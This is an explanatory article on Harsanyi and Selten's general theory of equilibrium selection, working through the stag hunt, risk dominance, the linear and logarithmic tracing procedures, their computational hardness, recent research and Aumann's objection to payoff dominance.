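# Harsanyi and Selten's General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games

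## Games with several equilibria and the search for a single solution

Equilibrium selection is the study of games in which rational players could settle on more than one stable pattern of behaviour. Such a pattern is usually defined as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one to another. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a procedure that selects exactly one equilibrium in every game with finitely many players and actions. They compared equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance, giving priority to payoff dominance. In 1995 Harsanyi proposed a different theory that makes no payoff comparisons between equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten shared the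 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics with John Nash, the mathematician who had introduced the equilibrium concept.

### The stag hunt

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A rational player who is unsure what the others will do assigns probabilities to their choices and picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff. The games considered here are noncooperative, meaning that no outside authority enforces agreements. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that each participant acts independently of the others.

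In the stag hunt, two hunters simultaneously choose between Stag and Hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. The version below is from van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), which adapts an example by the game theorist Robert Aumann. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the hunter who chooses the row.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
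| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against given strategies of the others. If the other hunter chooses Stag, the best reply is Stag, which earns 4, while Hare earns 3. If the other chooses Hare, the best reply is Hare, which earns 2, while Stag earns nothing. So both hunters choosing Stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing Hare. Both equilibria are strict, meaning that any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff (Harsanyi and Selten call such equilibria "strong").

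There is a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and it can represent either deliberate randomising or the other players' beliefs about what this player will do. If the other hunter chooses Stag with probability p, then Stag earns 4p on average and Hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. The two are equal when p is 2/3. When each hunter chooses Stag with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each expects 8/3. This equilibrium is not strict, because either hunter would do equally well with any other strategy.

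Mixed strategies matter to the general theory because some games have no equilibrium without them. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so one player would always gain by switching. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The difficulty is often that a game has too many equilibria. Apart from degenerate cases, a game with k equilibria in pure (unmixed) strategies has at least 2k − 1 equilibria in all. The stag hunt has exactly this minimum number, with two pure equilibria and three in total.

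One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. The Stag equilibrium, with 4 for each hunter, payoff-dominates both the Hare equilibrium, with 2 for each, and the mixed one. Both hunters therefore prefer the Stag equilibrium, but they may fail to reach it. A hunter who chooses Hare is sure of at least 2, whereas Stag yields a payoff only if the other hunter also chooses it. Stag is the better choice only if a hunter believes the chance of that is above 2/3.

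### Why several equilibria are a problem

Nash gave two justifications for his equilibrium concept in his 1950 doctoral thesis, and having several equilibria undermines only one of them. In what he called the "mass-action" interpretation, people drawn from large populations play the same game repeatedly and learn from experience which strategies do well. They need not be especially rational or even know the whole game. If their behaviour settles down, it settles into an equilibrium, and where there are several, the history of play determines which one.

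The other justification concerns a game that rational players who know its full structure play only once. In a passage reprinted in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Nash asked what a rational prediction of the players' behaviour would be. He assumed that the prediction "should be unique", that the players can deduce it, and that knowing it gives none of them a reason to depart from it. If the prediction assigned a player a strategy that was not a best reply to the others' predicted strategies, that player would foresee their behaviour and choose differently, making the prediction false. The prediction must therefore be a Nash equilibrium.

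This argument assumes a unique prediction rather than proving that one exists. In the stag hunt, it shows that a unique prediction, if rational players have one, is among the three equilibria, but it gives a hunter no way to tell which. Suppose both hunters are convinced that rational people play equilibrium strategies and know nothing more. One may then choose Stag with the first equilibrium in mind while the other chooses Hare with the second in mind, and they end with 0 and 3, a combination that is not an equilibrium. Mutual knowledge of rationality does not help either, because Stag is a best reply to a confident belief that the other will choose Stag, Hare is a best reply to the opposite belief, and rationality alone excludes neither belief. Van Damme points out that the defence of Nash equilibrium as a theory of rational play works only if players can coordinate on a single outcome,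 and that one way to do so would be for all of them to know a theory that selects one outcome in every game.

### Refinement and selection

Game theorists had a large body of work on narrowing down the equilibria of a game, much of it begun by Selten, but this is a different problem from selecting a single equilibrium. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) separates three problems: which agreements are self-enforcing, how players reach an agreement, and which one they are likely to reach. Refinements address the first problem by discarding Nash equilibria that rational players would not carry out.

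If one hunter in the stag hunt chooses first, in full view of the other, the second can adopt the strategy "Hare, whatever the first one does". The first hunter's best reply is Hare, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium with 2 for each. But the second hunter's threat is not credible. If the first chose Stag, the second would choose Stag too, because that earns 4 and Hare earns 3. Selten's concept of subgame perfection, introduced in 1965, excludes such equilibria by requiring equilibrium play in every part of the game that is itself a game, including parts the players never reach. Here it leaves only the outcome in which both choose Stag.

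When the hunters choose simultaneously, the game has no smaller part to examine separately, so subgame perfection rules out neither pure equilibrium. In Selten's later and stricter test, trembling-hand perfection (1975), players make mistakes with small probabilities, and an equilibrium passes only if it is the limit of equilibria in games with such mistakes as those probabilities approach zero. Both pure equilibria of the stag hunt pass easily. If the other hunter means to choose Stag but chooses Hare by mistake with probability e, Stag remains the better choice as long as e is below 1/3. If the other hunter means to choose Hare but chooses Stag by mistake with probability e, Hare remains better as long as e is below 2/3.

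In a strict equilibrium, any player who deviates alone loses a definite amount, so a small enough disturbance to the players' reliability or to the payoffs cannot make deviating profitable. Van Damme accordingly observes that strict equilibria pass every test of self-enforcement that anyone had proposed. A stricter refinement of the same kind would not help, since the Hare equilibrium has no defect that would rule it out. Choosing between it and its rival requires comparing the two. One possible basis is their different tolerances for error, 1/3 and 2/3, and risk dominance makes this comparison precise.

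### Three demands on a solution

Harsanyi and Selten set out in advance the requirements for a solution, which van Damme reduces to three postulates. A theory of rationality must prescribe a single strategy, possibly mixed, for each player. The prescription must be self-enforcing, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. The theory must also apply to every game, regardless of the context in which the game arises.

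The demand for universal application is the contentious one. Harsanyi and Selten call it the assumption of endogenous expectations. It requires the solution to depend only on the mathematical structure of the game. Two games with the same players, strategies and payoffs must have the same solution, even if one is played by old friends with an established custom and the other by strangers. The names of the strategies, the habits of the population and earlier events can affect the solution only if the modeller writes them into the game.

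If expectations are endogenous, the solution depends only on the game's structure. A symmetric game, which looks the same after the players change places, must therefore have a solution in which the players use corresponding strategies and get equal payoffs. In the battle of the sexes, a couple choose separately between two events and want above all to attend the same one. If they meet at the event she prefers, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If they meet at his, the payoffs are reversed, and if they miss each other, both get nothing. The two pure equilibria are strict, but each favours one partner, and the game's structure gives no basis for choosing between them. The solution must therefore be the mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to his or her own favourite with probability 3/4. They then miss each other with probability 5/8, and each has an expected payoff of 3/4, less than the 1 that even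 the disfavoured partner gets in a pure equilibrium.

That is a serious drawback, and real couples avoid it by using the kind of context that the postulate excludes. Harsanyi and Selten have to answer that a theory relying on context would no longer be a theory of rational play in the game as described. If the couple have a custom, or can toss a coin that both of them see, they are playing a different game, and the modeller should describe that one.

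Endogenous expectations also limit what players may infer from each other's earlier moves. Suppose that, before the battle of the sexes, the woman turned down a sure payoff of 2 that would have ended the game. Many game theorists would reason that she would hardly give up 2 to get 1, so she must be aiming for the outcome worth 3, and the man should go to her event. This is forward induction, which interprets past actions as parts of a sensible plan. Harsanyi and Selten's postulates rule it out. Under them, the solution of the battle of the sexes depends only on that game's own structure. It is the mixed equilibrium, worth 3/4 to her, and her refusal of 2 is treated as a mistake. Van Damme shows that the two approaches cannot be reconciled. Forward induction favours her if she had the outside option and him if he had it, so anyone who accepts it must allow the solution of the battle of the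 sexes to vary with the context. Van Damme regards both positions as coherent and leaves readers to choose between them.

The stag hunt has three equilibria, all of which are self-enforcing and treat the hunters alike. The postulates require only that a theory always pick the same one, so Harsanyi and Selten needed a further principle to choose among them. They modeled it on bargaining theory.

### From Nash's bargaining problem to the book of 1988

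Nash himself encountered this difficulty in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, published in January 1953. In the paper's negotiation model, two bargainers state their demands simultaneously. If the demands are jointly feasible, each receives what he asked for. Otherwise, both get only what they had without an agreement. Suppose they are dividing a sum of 1. Demands of one half each form an equilibrium, because asking for more destroys the agreement and asking for less only reduces a bargainer's own share. The same is true of 0.7 and 0.3, and of every other pair of demands that adds up to 1. Nash proposed to escape what he called "this troublesome non-uniqueness" by comparing the stability of the equilibria.

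Nash made the limit on feasible demands uncertain. Demands that slightly exceed the available sum now succeed with some probability h, which falls rapidly towards zero as the excess grows. If the bargainers demand d₁ and d₂, their expected gains are d₁h and d₂h. The pair of demands that maximises the product d₁d₂h is an equilibrium of this modified game because, with d₂ held fixed, the d₁ that maximises the product also maximises d₁h. The first bargainer therefore cannot gain by changing d₁, and the same reasoning applies to the second. As the uncertainty shrinks, this pair approaches the feasible division with the largest product of gains, here one half each, and under regular forms of uncertainty no other equilibrium remains. That division is the Nash bargaining solution, which he had derived from general axioms in 1950.

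In their 1957 textbook, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa granted that Nash's argument was ingenious and mathematically sound but could not see why it was relevant. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, showed that the result depends on the kind of blurring. If the chance of success falls off more steeply for one bargainer than for the other, an unequal division becomes the stable one, and every efficient division that leaves both bargainers something is stable in this sense for exactly one weighting of the two. Nash's result therefore assumes equal weighting. A theorist who accepts endogenous expectations can defend that assumption by arguing that a bare description of the bargaining game gives no reason to weight one player more heavily, but this defence relies on the postulate of endogenous expectations rather than on the blurring.

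In a 1964 paper, Harsanyi proposed a solution, based on risk dominance, for all finite noncooperative games. He met Selten the following year at a game theory workshop in Jerusalem, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings. They first worked together on bargaining. Their joint paper in the January 1972 issue of *Management Science* extended Nash's solution to bargainers with incomplete information, who do not know each other's payoffs for certain. Van Damme said at a 1994 seminar, published by Kuhn and colleagues, that the general theory grew out of this attempt. Harsanyi and Selten wrote that they had wanted their definition of risk dominance to reproduce Nash's bargaining result.

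In 1975 Harsanyi added the tracing procedure, a method for moving from players' provisional expectations to an equilibrium. The biographical entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* describes the search for a unique solution to every game as a major theme of his work, and his book with Selten as its high point.

The book took most of a decade to write, and its chapters circulated as working papers at Bielefeld University, where Selten then taught. The opening chapter appeared in 1980 as *A non-cooperative solution theory with cooperative applications*. Later that year, Harsanyi and Selten adopted the book's final title for a chapter on games in standard form, the format in which the theory represents games. A chapter on the consequences of desirable properties followed in 1982 and one on the solution concept itself in 1984. Catalogues now date these later drafts 2017, the year they went online.

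The discarded title suggests the scale of the project. Nash had proposed that theorists analyse cooperative games, in which players can make binding agreements, by modelling the negotiations as moves in a larger noncooperative game. This method gives a definite answer only if the larger game has a definite solution, so a theory that selected one equilibrium in every game would solve cooperative games too. Harsanyi and Selten claimed that their theory did this when MIT Press published the book in June 1988, with an introduction by Aumann. They applied it to bargaining with transaction costs, to trade between one seller and several buyers, and to bargaining in which one or both sides lack information about the other.

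## Risk dominance and the tracing procedure, 1975 to 1988

Risk dominance ranks two equilibria by where players would end up if they were unsure which of the two the others would play. Harsanyi and Selten defined it with a short formula for games with two players and two strategies each, and with the method of Harsanyi's *The tracing procedure* (1975) for larger games. The two definitions agree wherever both apply.

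### Deviation losses

A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is the amount that player loses by switching strategies while the other player does not. In the stag hunt, a hunter who deviates from the Stag equilibrium gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. A hunter who deviates from the Hare equilibrium gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 at Stag and 2 × 2 = 4 at Hare, so Hare risk-dominates Stag even though both hunters get twice as much at Stag.

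The losses also determine how much confidence a hunter needs before choosing each action. A hunter needs 2/3 for Stag, which is the loss at Hare divided by the sum of the two losses, and 1/3 for Hare, which is the loss at Stag divided by that sum. In Van Damme's restatement of the product rule, an equilibrium risk-dominates its rival if the confidence levels that the two players need for it add up to less than 1. They add up to 4/3 for Stag and 2/3 for Hare, so Hare risk-dominates Stag.

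A third version of the rule is geometric. Each pair of beliefs about the two hunters is a point in a unit square. Hare is the best reply for both hunters in a region with area 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and Stag is the best reply for both in a region with area 1/9. The ratio of the areas is 4 to 1, the same as the ratio of the products of losses.

The product comes from Nash's bargaining theory. If two bargainers each name one of two possible divisions and get nothing unless they name the same one, a bargainer who deviates alone loses his whole share, so the deviation losses equal the shares. An equal division of 1 has a product of 0.25 and a division into 0.7 and 0.3 has a product of 0.21, so the equal division risk-dominates the other, in agreement with the Nash bargaining solution.

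### The four axioms

Harsanyi and Selten also derived the rule from four axioms for two-player, two-strategy games with two strict equilibria. Completeness requires that in each game exactly one equilibrium risk-dominates the other, or neither does. Symmetry requires that neither dominates if the game treats the players alike but each prefers a different equilibrium, as in the battle of the sexes. Best-reply invariance requires that two games have the same ranking if the players' best replies to every belief are the same in both. Payoff monotonicity requires that if an equilibrium dominates or ties with the other, it dominates after one player's payoff at that equilibrium is raised and nothing else changes.

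These axioms imply that Hare dominates Stag in the stag hunt. The proof starts with a game in which the players get nothing unless they choose alike. If both choose Stag, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2, and if both choose Hare, the payoffs are reversed. By symmetry, neither equilibrium dominates. Raising player 2's payoff at Hare from 1 to 4 makes Hare dominate, by monotonicity. Halving all of player 2's payoffs then gives a game in which each player gets 1 at Stag and 2 at Hare, without changing anyone's best replies. Adding 3 to each player's payoff whenever the other chooses Stag also leaves best replies unchanged, because the bonus does not depend on the player's own choice. The result is the stag hunt, so by best-reply invariance Hare dominates there too.

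In the last step, the bonus changes the equilibrium that both players prefer from Hare to Stag. The axiom of best-reply invariance still requires the same ranking in both games, so risk dominance cannot depend on which equilibrium the players prefer. Anyone who thinks rational players should give weight to their common interest must reject that axiom or, as Harsanyi and Selten did, add payoff dominance as a separate criterion.

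### The linear tracing procedure

The tracing procedure starts from a prior, a set of provisional probabilities about what each player will do. If each player chose the best reply to the prior, their plans might contradict it. If everyone can work out that a player will choose Hare, it makes no sense to keep believing that the player will probably choose Stag. The procedure removes such contradictions gradually. Harsanyi's *The tracing procedure* (1987) is subtitled "a self-correcting reasoning procedure".

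In the linear version, a number t rises from 0 to 1. At stage t, a player's payoff from a strategy is

t × (the real payoff, given the others' current plans) + (1 − t) × (the expected payoff against the prior).

At t = 0 only the prior matters, and each player normally has a single best reply to it. These replies form the starting equilibrium. At t = 1 the players face the original game. The procedure follows the starting equilibrium as t rises, changing a player's plan whenever it stops being a best reply, and selects the equilibrium it reaches at t = 1. Van Damme suggests reading t as the players' degree of confidence in the emerging solution.

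In a two-player game, each player at stage t reasons as if the opponent will follow the prior with probability 1 − t and the current plan with probability t. In the stag hunt, a hunter plans Stag as long as the resulting probability that the other chooses Stag is above 2/3.

Suppose the prior probability of choosing Stag is 0.5 for player 1 and 0.9 for player 2. Player 1 expects player 2 to choose Stag with probability 0.9, and so plans Stag. Player 2 expects player 1 to choose Stag with probability 0.5, and so plans Hare. These plans are not an equilibrium of the stag hunt, so one player has to switch. As t rises, player 1 gives more weight to player 2's plan to choose Hare, and the probability of Stag that player 1 faces falls as 0.9(1 − t). It reaches the threshold of 2/3 when t is about 0.26. Player 2 gives more weight to player 1's plan to choose Stag, and the probability that player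 2 faces rises as 0.5 + 0.5t, which would reach 2/3 only at t = 1/3. Player 1 therefore switches first, to Hare. Both players then plan Hare, their reason to do so grows as t rises, and the path ends at the Hare equilibrium.

If the prior for player 1 is 0.6 instead, the opening plans are the same but the order of switching changes. The probability that player 1 plays Stag, as player 2 sees it, is now 0.6 + 0.4t. It reaches 2/3 when t is about 0.17, before player 1 has reason to switch, so player 2 switches to Stag and the path ends at the Stag equilibrium. Changing one prior probability by 0.1 therefore reverses the outcome, so the procedure can be no more convincing than the prior it uses.

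### Where the prior comes from

Under endogenous expectations, the prior has to come from the game itself. To compare two equilibria, Harsanyi and Selten imagine that each player believes the others already know which of the two is the solution. The player gives the first equilibrium some probability z and the second 1 − z, and chooses the best reply to that belief. The others know that the player reasons this way but do not know z, so they treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The prior probability of a strategy is the share of z values for which it is the best reply.

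In the stag hunt, a hunter chooses Stag if z is above 2/3, which happens for one third of the values, so the prior gives Stag a probability of 1/3. Each hunter requires 2/3, so both plan to choose Hare at t = 0 and neither ever switches.

The same calculation shows why the two definitions of risk dominance agree. If player 1 needs confidence c₁ to choose the first equilibrium's strategy, the prior probability that player 1 chooses it is 1 − c₁. Player 2 then plans to choose it too if 1 − c₁ is greater than c₂, that is, if c₁ + c₂ is less than 1. Player 1's condition is identical, so in two-player, two-strategy games the opening plans already form the risk-dominant equilibrium, and the tracing procedure leaves them unchanged except in ties. This result depends on the uniform distribution over z, which applies the old and disputed principle that a person with no reason to favour any possibility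 should treat them all as equally likely.

### Larger games

Harsanyi and Selten use the tracing procedure to define risk dominance in larger games. To compare two equilibria, they first set aside players who have the same strategy in both. They then delete strategies outside the smallest formation that contains the two equilibria. A formation is a set of strategies that includes every best reply to beliefs confined to that set. They construct the prior as before and apply the tracing procedure to it. If the path ends at one of the two equilibria, that equilibrium risk-dominates the other; otherwise neither does.

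In a stag hunt with n players, risk dominance depends on the number of players. Hare yields x for certain, where x is between 0 and 1, while Stag yields 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise. A player chooses Stag if z, the probability they assign to all the others choosing Stag, is above x. Because z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the prior probability of Stag is 1 − x for each player. The chance that all n − 1 others choose Stag is (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, and the Stag equilibrium is risk-dominant if that chance exceeds x. This requires x to be below 0.5 with two players, about 0.38 with three, and about 0.18 with ten. Carlsson and van Damme's model, in which players are slightly uncertain about the payoffs, gives a limit of 1/n, which is stricter with more than two players.

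The construction awkwardly assumes that each player, while forming a plan, believes the others will all follow the same equilibrium, so that they all choose Stag or all choose Hare. The prior built from these plans then treats the players' choices as independent. Werner Güth objected in 1985 that such correlated beliefs can misrepresent the strategic situation, and proposed a separate, independent z for each opponent. This change can reverse the result. With three players and x = 0.3, Harsanyi and Selten's prior gives each player a 0.7 chance of choosing Stag, so two others both do so with probability 0.49, and Stag is risk-dominant. In Güth's version, a player chooses Stag only if the product of two independent z values exceeds 0.3, which has a probability of about 0.34. Two others then both choose Stag with probability of about 0.11, and Hare is risk-dominant.

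Risk dominance can also fail to be transitive in games larger than two by two, as in the following two-player game. The numbers are the row player's payoffs, and the other player's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The game has three strict equilibria, in which both players choose A, both choose B or both choose C. C can be ignored when comparing A with B, because it is never a best reply to a mixture of the two. A player who deviates from the A equilibrium to B loses 2, while one who deviates from the B equilibrium to A loses only 1. The products of the two players' losses are therefore 4 and 1, so A risk-dominates B. For the same reason, B risk-dominates C and C risk-dominates A. Payoff dominance cannot break this cycle, since all three equilibria give each player 2. A theory meant to select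 a single solution therefore needs a further rule for combining pairwise comparisons.

### Branching paths and the logarithmic procedure

The linear procedure fails if two players want to switch at the same moment. In the stag hunt, this happens with prior probabilities of 0.55 for player 1 and 0.9 for player 2. The opening plans are again Stag for player 1 and Hare for player 2, and both players become indifferent when t is about 0.26. The path then branches, and the procedure gives no reason to take one branch rather than another. The path leads to the Hare equilibrium if player 1 switches, to the Stag equilibrium if player 2 switches, and to the mixed equilibrium if both begin to mix.

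The linear path is unique for almost all priors, but a theory meant for every game must also cover the exceptions, which symmetric games produce systematically. In the battle of the sexes, the prior for comparing the two pure equilibria gives each partner a 3/4 chance of going to his or her favourite event. These probabilities are the mixed equilibrium, so both partners are indifferent between the events from the start.

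Harsanyi's remedy was the logarithmic tracing procedure. It adds to each player's payoff a small term proportional to

ε(1 − t) × (the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the player gives to his or her strategies).

The logarithm of a probability falls without bound as the probability approaches zero, so players give every strategy some positive probability. This smooths the sudden switches of the linear path and leaves exactly one equilibrium at t = 0. The procedure follows the path from there to t = 1 with ε held fixed, then takes the limit of the endpoints as ε shrinks to zero. In the battle of the sexes, the added term treats the partners alike, so the path leads to the mixed equilibrium and neither pure equilibrium risk-dominates the other, as the symmetry axiom requires.

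Harsanyi and Selten believed that this construction always worked, but their argument had a gap. In 1991 Stephen Schanuel, Leo Simon and William Zame pointed out that the continuation of the path need not be a single curve and that nothing guaranteed that the endpoints would approach a limit. Van Damme reports that they also closed the gap. Polynomial equations describe the equilibria along the path, and the geometry of such equations implies that for all but finitely many values of ε, exactly one smooth curve leaves the starting point. The endpoints of these curves converge as ε approaches zero, and the finitely many exceptions do not affect the limit. The logarithmic procedure therefore selects one equilibrium for every game and every prior, and it agrees with the linear procedure whenever the linear path is unique.

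### The cost of finding the selected equilibrium

The tracing procedure is a homotopy method. Such methods start with an easy problem, transform it continuously into the hard one, and follow the solution along the way. In *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, Herings and Peeters (2006) attribute the success of these methods to a theorem that Felix Browder published in 1960, which guarantees that a connected set of solutions joins the two problems. They compare following such a path to fleeing through a haunted house in which no room has more than two doors. A visitor who never turns back cannot enter the same room twice and must eventually reach a room with only one door. Their survey describes several algorithms that compute the equilibrium that the tracing procedure selects.

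The path that linear tracing follows may, however, have an enormous number of steps. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2018), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding the equilibrium it selects is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. This means that it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Finding even one Nash equilibrium is already hard in general, but a proposed equilibrium is easy to check by seeing whether any player gains by deviating. No comparable check is known for whether an equilibrium is the one that tracing selects, and the obvious way to find out is to follow the whole path.

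The proof encodes a very large network of one-way lines in a game's payoffs, so that tracing the game amounts to following one line from its start to its end. Goldberg and colleagues extended the result to starting games derived from a prior, using a uniform distribution over strategies. They gave each player an extra strategy so bad that no one would use it, but the prior still assigns it some probability, which is enough to steer the opponent's opening plan. They also showed that the path of a homotopy method can reverse direction exponentially many times, with t falling as well as rising. This makes it hard to interpret t as growing confidence, because the players would have to lose and regain confidence repeatedly.

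The hardness result concerns the worst case, and small games like the stag hunt remain easy to trace by hand. The result counts against tracing as an account of how real people or machines could coordinate in large games, since they would often be unable to work out which equilibrium the theory selects. It does not refute a theory about ideally rational players, who can calculate without limit.

### Recent work on tracing

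Current research treats tracing mainly as a way to compute equilibria. In a game with successive moves, a player who may face ten choices between two actions has up to 1,024 complete plans, and the standard table of strategies lists them all. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2025) extends linear and logarithmic tracing to the sequence form, which is more compact because it assigns probabilities to sequences of actions instead of complete plans. These versions work for any number of players and lead to equilibria that are robust to small mistakes by the players.

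Hou and colleagues tested linear and logarithmic tracing on random games, 20 of each size, against a third method that also uses logarithmic terms but no prior. In one family of three-player games, with seven successive moves and two actions at each, linear tracing exceeded the limits on time or steps in 70% of cases, logarithmic tracing in 25% and the third method in none. At the largest size in that family, all three usually failed. In a second family, with a different information structure, linear tracing failed in at most 5% of cases. The starting points were random, so these experiments measure how reliably each method finds some equilibrium, not which equilibrium rational players should choose. *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (2026) has the same computational aim and also uses logarithmic terms to keep the path smooth.

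In *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (November 2026), Dong and Zhang study equilibrium selection in games where players get positive payoffs if they all choose the same action and nothing otherwise. Harsanyi's logarithmic procedure starts from best replies to a prior and uses a small auxiliary logarithmic term that eventually vanishes. Dong and Zhang use no prior. At the start of their path only the logarithmic term counts, so every player chooses all actions with equal probability. The weight then shifts gradually to the real payoffs.

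Dong and Zhang proved that, for two players, their path leads to the action with the largest sum of the square roots of the two payoffs, provided that one action has the largest sum. Risk dominance between two such actions depends instead on the product of the payoffs, so the two rules can select different actions. Suppose one action gives the players 16 and 1 and the other gives them 5 each. The square roots add up to 5 for the first and about 4.5 for the second, so their path leads to the first. The products are 16 and 25, so the second is risk-dominant. Harsanyi's procedure also leads to the second, even from a prior that gives both actions equal probability. With three players, the square-root rule can fail. In Dong and Zhang's example, one action gives the players 16, 1 and 1, and another gives them 4.41 each. The second has the larger sum of square roots, but the path leads to the first.

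## The full method of 1988 and the priority of payoff dominance

The 1988 method uses risk dominance only near its end. Harsanyi and Selten first rewrite the game, split it into parts and simplify it until only a few candidate equilibria remain. They compare these by payoff dominance, and use risk dominance only where payoff dominance gives no ranking. In the stag hunt, Hare is risk-dominant, but the theory selects Stag because it applies payoff dominance first.

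### From the game to a set of candidates

The method begins by putting the game in standard form, which splits each player into agents, one for each point where the player may have to decide. A woman who first decides whether to take a sure payment and later decides which of two events to attend becomes two agents with the same payoffs. The standard form also records which player each agent belongs to. Van Damme writes that Harsanyi and Selten used separate agents to get sensible choices even at decision points that play never reaches, and kept this record so that all the agents of one player would hold the same expectations about everyone else.

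Harsanyi and Selten then add small mistakes, as in trembling-hand perfection, giving every action the same minimum probability ε. They solve the game with these mistakes and take the limit of the solution as ε shrinks to zero. With mistakes, play reaches every decision point with some probability, so threats that nobody would carry out no longer work. They do not prove that the limit exists, but they cite an unpublished 1977 working paper, which suggests that there should be no difficulty.

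Harsanyi and Selten next look for cells, which are groups of agents whose best choices do not depend on what anyone outside the group does. Outsiders may rescale the group's payoffs or shift them by a constant, but neither changes which action is best. A subgame that begins after some earlier move is a typical cell. Harsanyi and Selten solve the smallest cells first, then the rest of the game with those choices fixed. In games with successive moves, this means reasoning backwards from the end.

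Within each part, Harsanyi and Selten remove inferior actions. An action is inferior if some other action is a best reply to all the same beliefs and to further beliefs as well. Every weakly dominated action, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse, is inferior, but so are some others. Suppose a player can bet on whether the other player will show heads or tails, which pays 2 if correct and nothing otherwise, or decline to bet, which pays 1. Declining is a best reply only if the player thinks heads and tails equally likely, and betting on heads is then just as good. Betting on heads is also the best reply if the player thinks heads more likely, so declining is inferior. Harsanyi and Selten also take actions between which a player is indifferent whatever the others do and replace them with an equal mixture. If a removal creates new cells, they solve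 those first.

In the simplified game, Harsanyi and Selten look for the smallest formations, those that contain no smaller formation. A strict equilibrium always qualifies, because each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others' strategies. Mitzkewitz (2017) explains in *Equilibrium Selection and Simple Signaling Games* that they introduced these formations because some games have no strict equilibrium, and they wanted something with similar stability in every game. Matching pennies, for example, has no strict equilibrium, and its only formation is the whole game. Harsanyi and Selten apply the tracing procedure inside each smallest formation, starting from a prior that gives equal probability to each of a player's strategies in that formation. The resulting equilibria make up the first candidate set.

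Few of these steps affect the stag hunt. Each hunter decides once and so has a single agent, neither hunter forms a cell alone, and neither action is inferior. The smallest formations are the two strict equilibria, which become the candidates. The mixed equilibrium is not a candidate because the only formation that contains it is the whole game.

### Choosing among the candidates

A candidate that payoff-dominates another eliminates it, whatever their relative risk. If neither payoff-dominates the other, risk dominance decides between them. Harsanyi and Selten keep the candidates that are least dominated and repeat the comparison among the survivors until no more drop out. In the stag hunt, Stag payoff-dominates Hare and is the only survivor, so there is no need to calculate risk dominance.

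If several candidates survive, Harsanyi and Selten average them, use the average as a prior and trace an equilibrium from it. This equilibrium replaces the tied candidates and is compared with any eliminated in the previous round. In the battle of the sexes, the two pure equilibria tie, and tracing from their average leads to the mixed equilibrium. In the game where A risk-dominates B, B risk-dominates C and C risk-dominates A, the average gives each strategy a probability of 1/3, which is already a mixed equilibrium. Each player's expected payoff is then 1, although any of the three strict equilibria would give both players 2. The theory can therefore select an equilibrium that every original candidate payoff-dominates, because it applies payoff dominance only to equilibria still under consideration.

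Aumann, whom Mitzkewitz quotes, compared the theory in his foreword to the first heavier-than-air flying machine and wrote that its main implication was "that it can be done". Applying the theory is laborious even in small games. Mitzkewitz used it to solve what is probably the simplest class of games that captures the essence of signalling. A sender of one of two types either ends the game or passes the move to a receiver, who does not know the sender's type and chooses between two responses. Mitzkewitz's working paper covers only the cases without ties and is nearly sixty pages long.

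### The case for collective rationality

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first because they assumed that rational players can rely on collective rationality. If both hunters do better at Stag and both know it, they should be able to count on each other to choose it. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) connects this view with a principle of tacit bargaining from the economist Thomas Schelling. The hunters know that they would agree on Stag if they could meet, so they can reach the same conclusion without meeting.

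Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming collective rationality, and they illustrate their objection with a bet. Someone who accepts the bet wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both do better if both accept than if both decline, so payoff dominance recommends accepting. But accepting has a positive expected value only for someone who is more than 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first. They add that Harsanyi and Selten knew the justification for their ranking was questionable.

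The ranking also makes the complete theory violate best-reply invariance, one of the four axioms behind risk dominance, because the solution depends on which equilibrium the players prefer.

### Aumann's objection

Aumann argued against a natural defence of payoff dominance, which is that the hunters could agree on Stag before setting out. He held that such an agreement would be worthless. Harsanyi and Selten discussed his argument in the postscript of their book, and he published it in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Whatever a hunter intends to do, he wants the other to choose Stag, because that raises his own payoff from 0 to 4 if he chooses Stag and from 2 to 3 if he chooses Hare. He would therefore promise Stag in either case, so the other learns nothing from the promise and has as much reason to doubt him as before.

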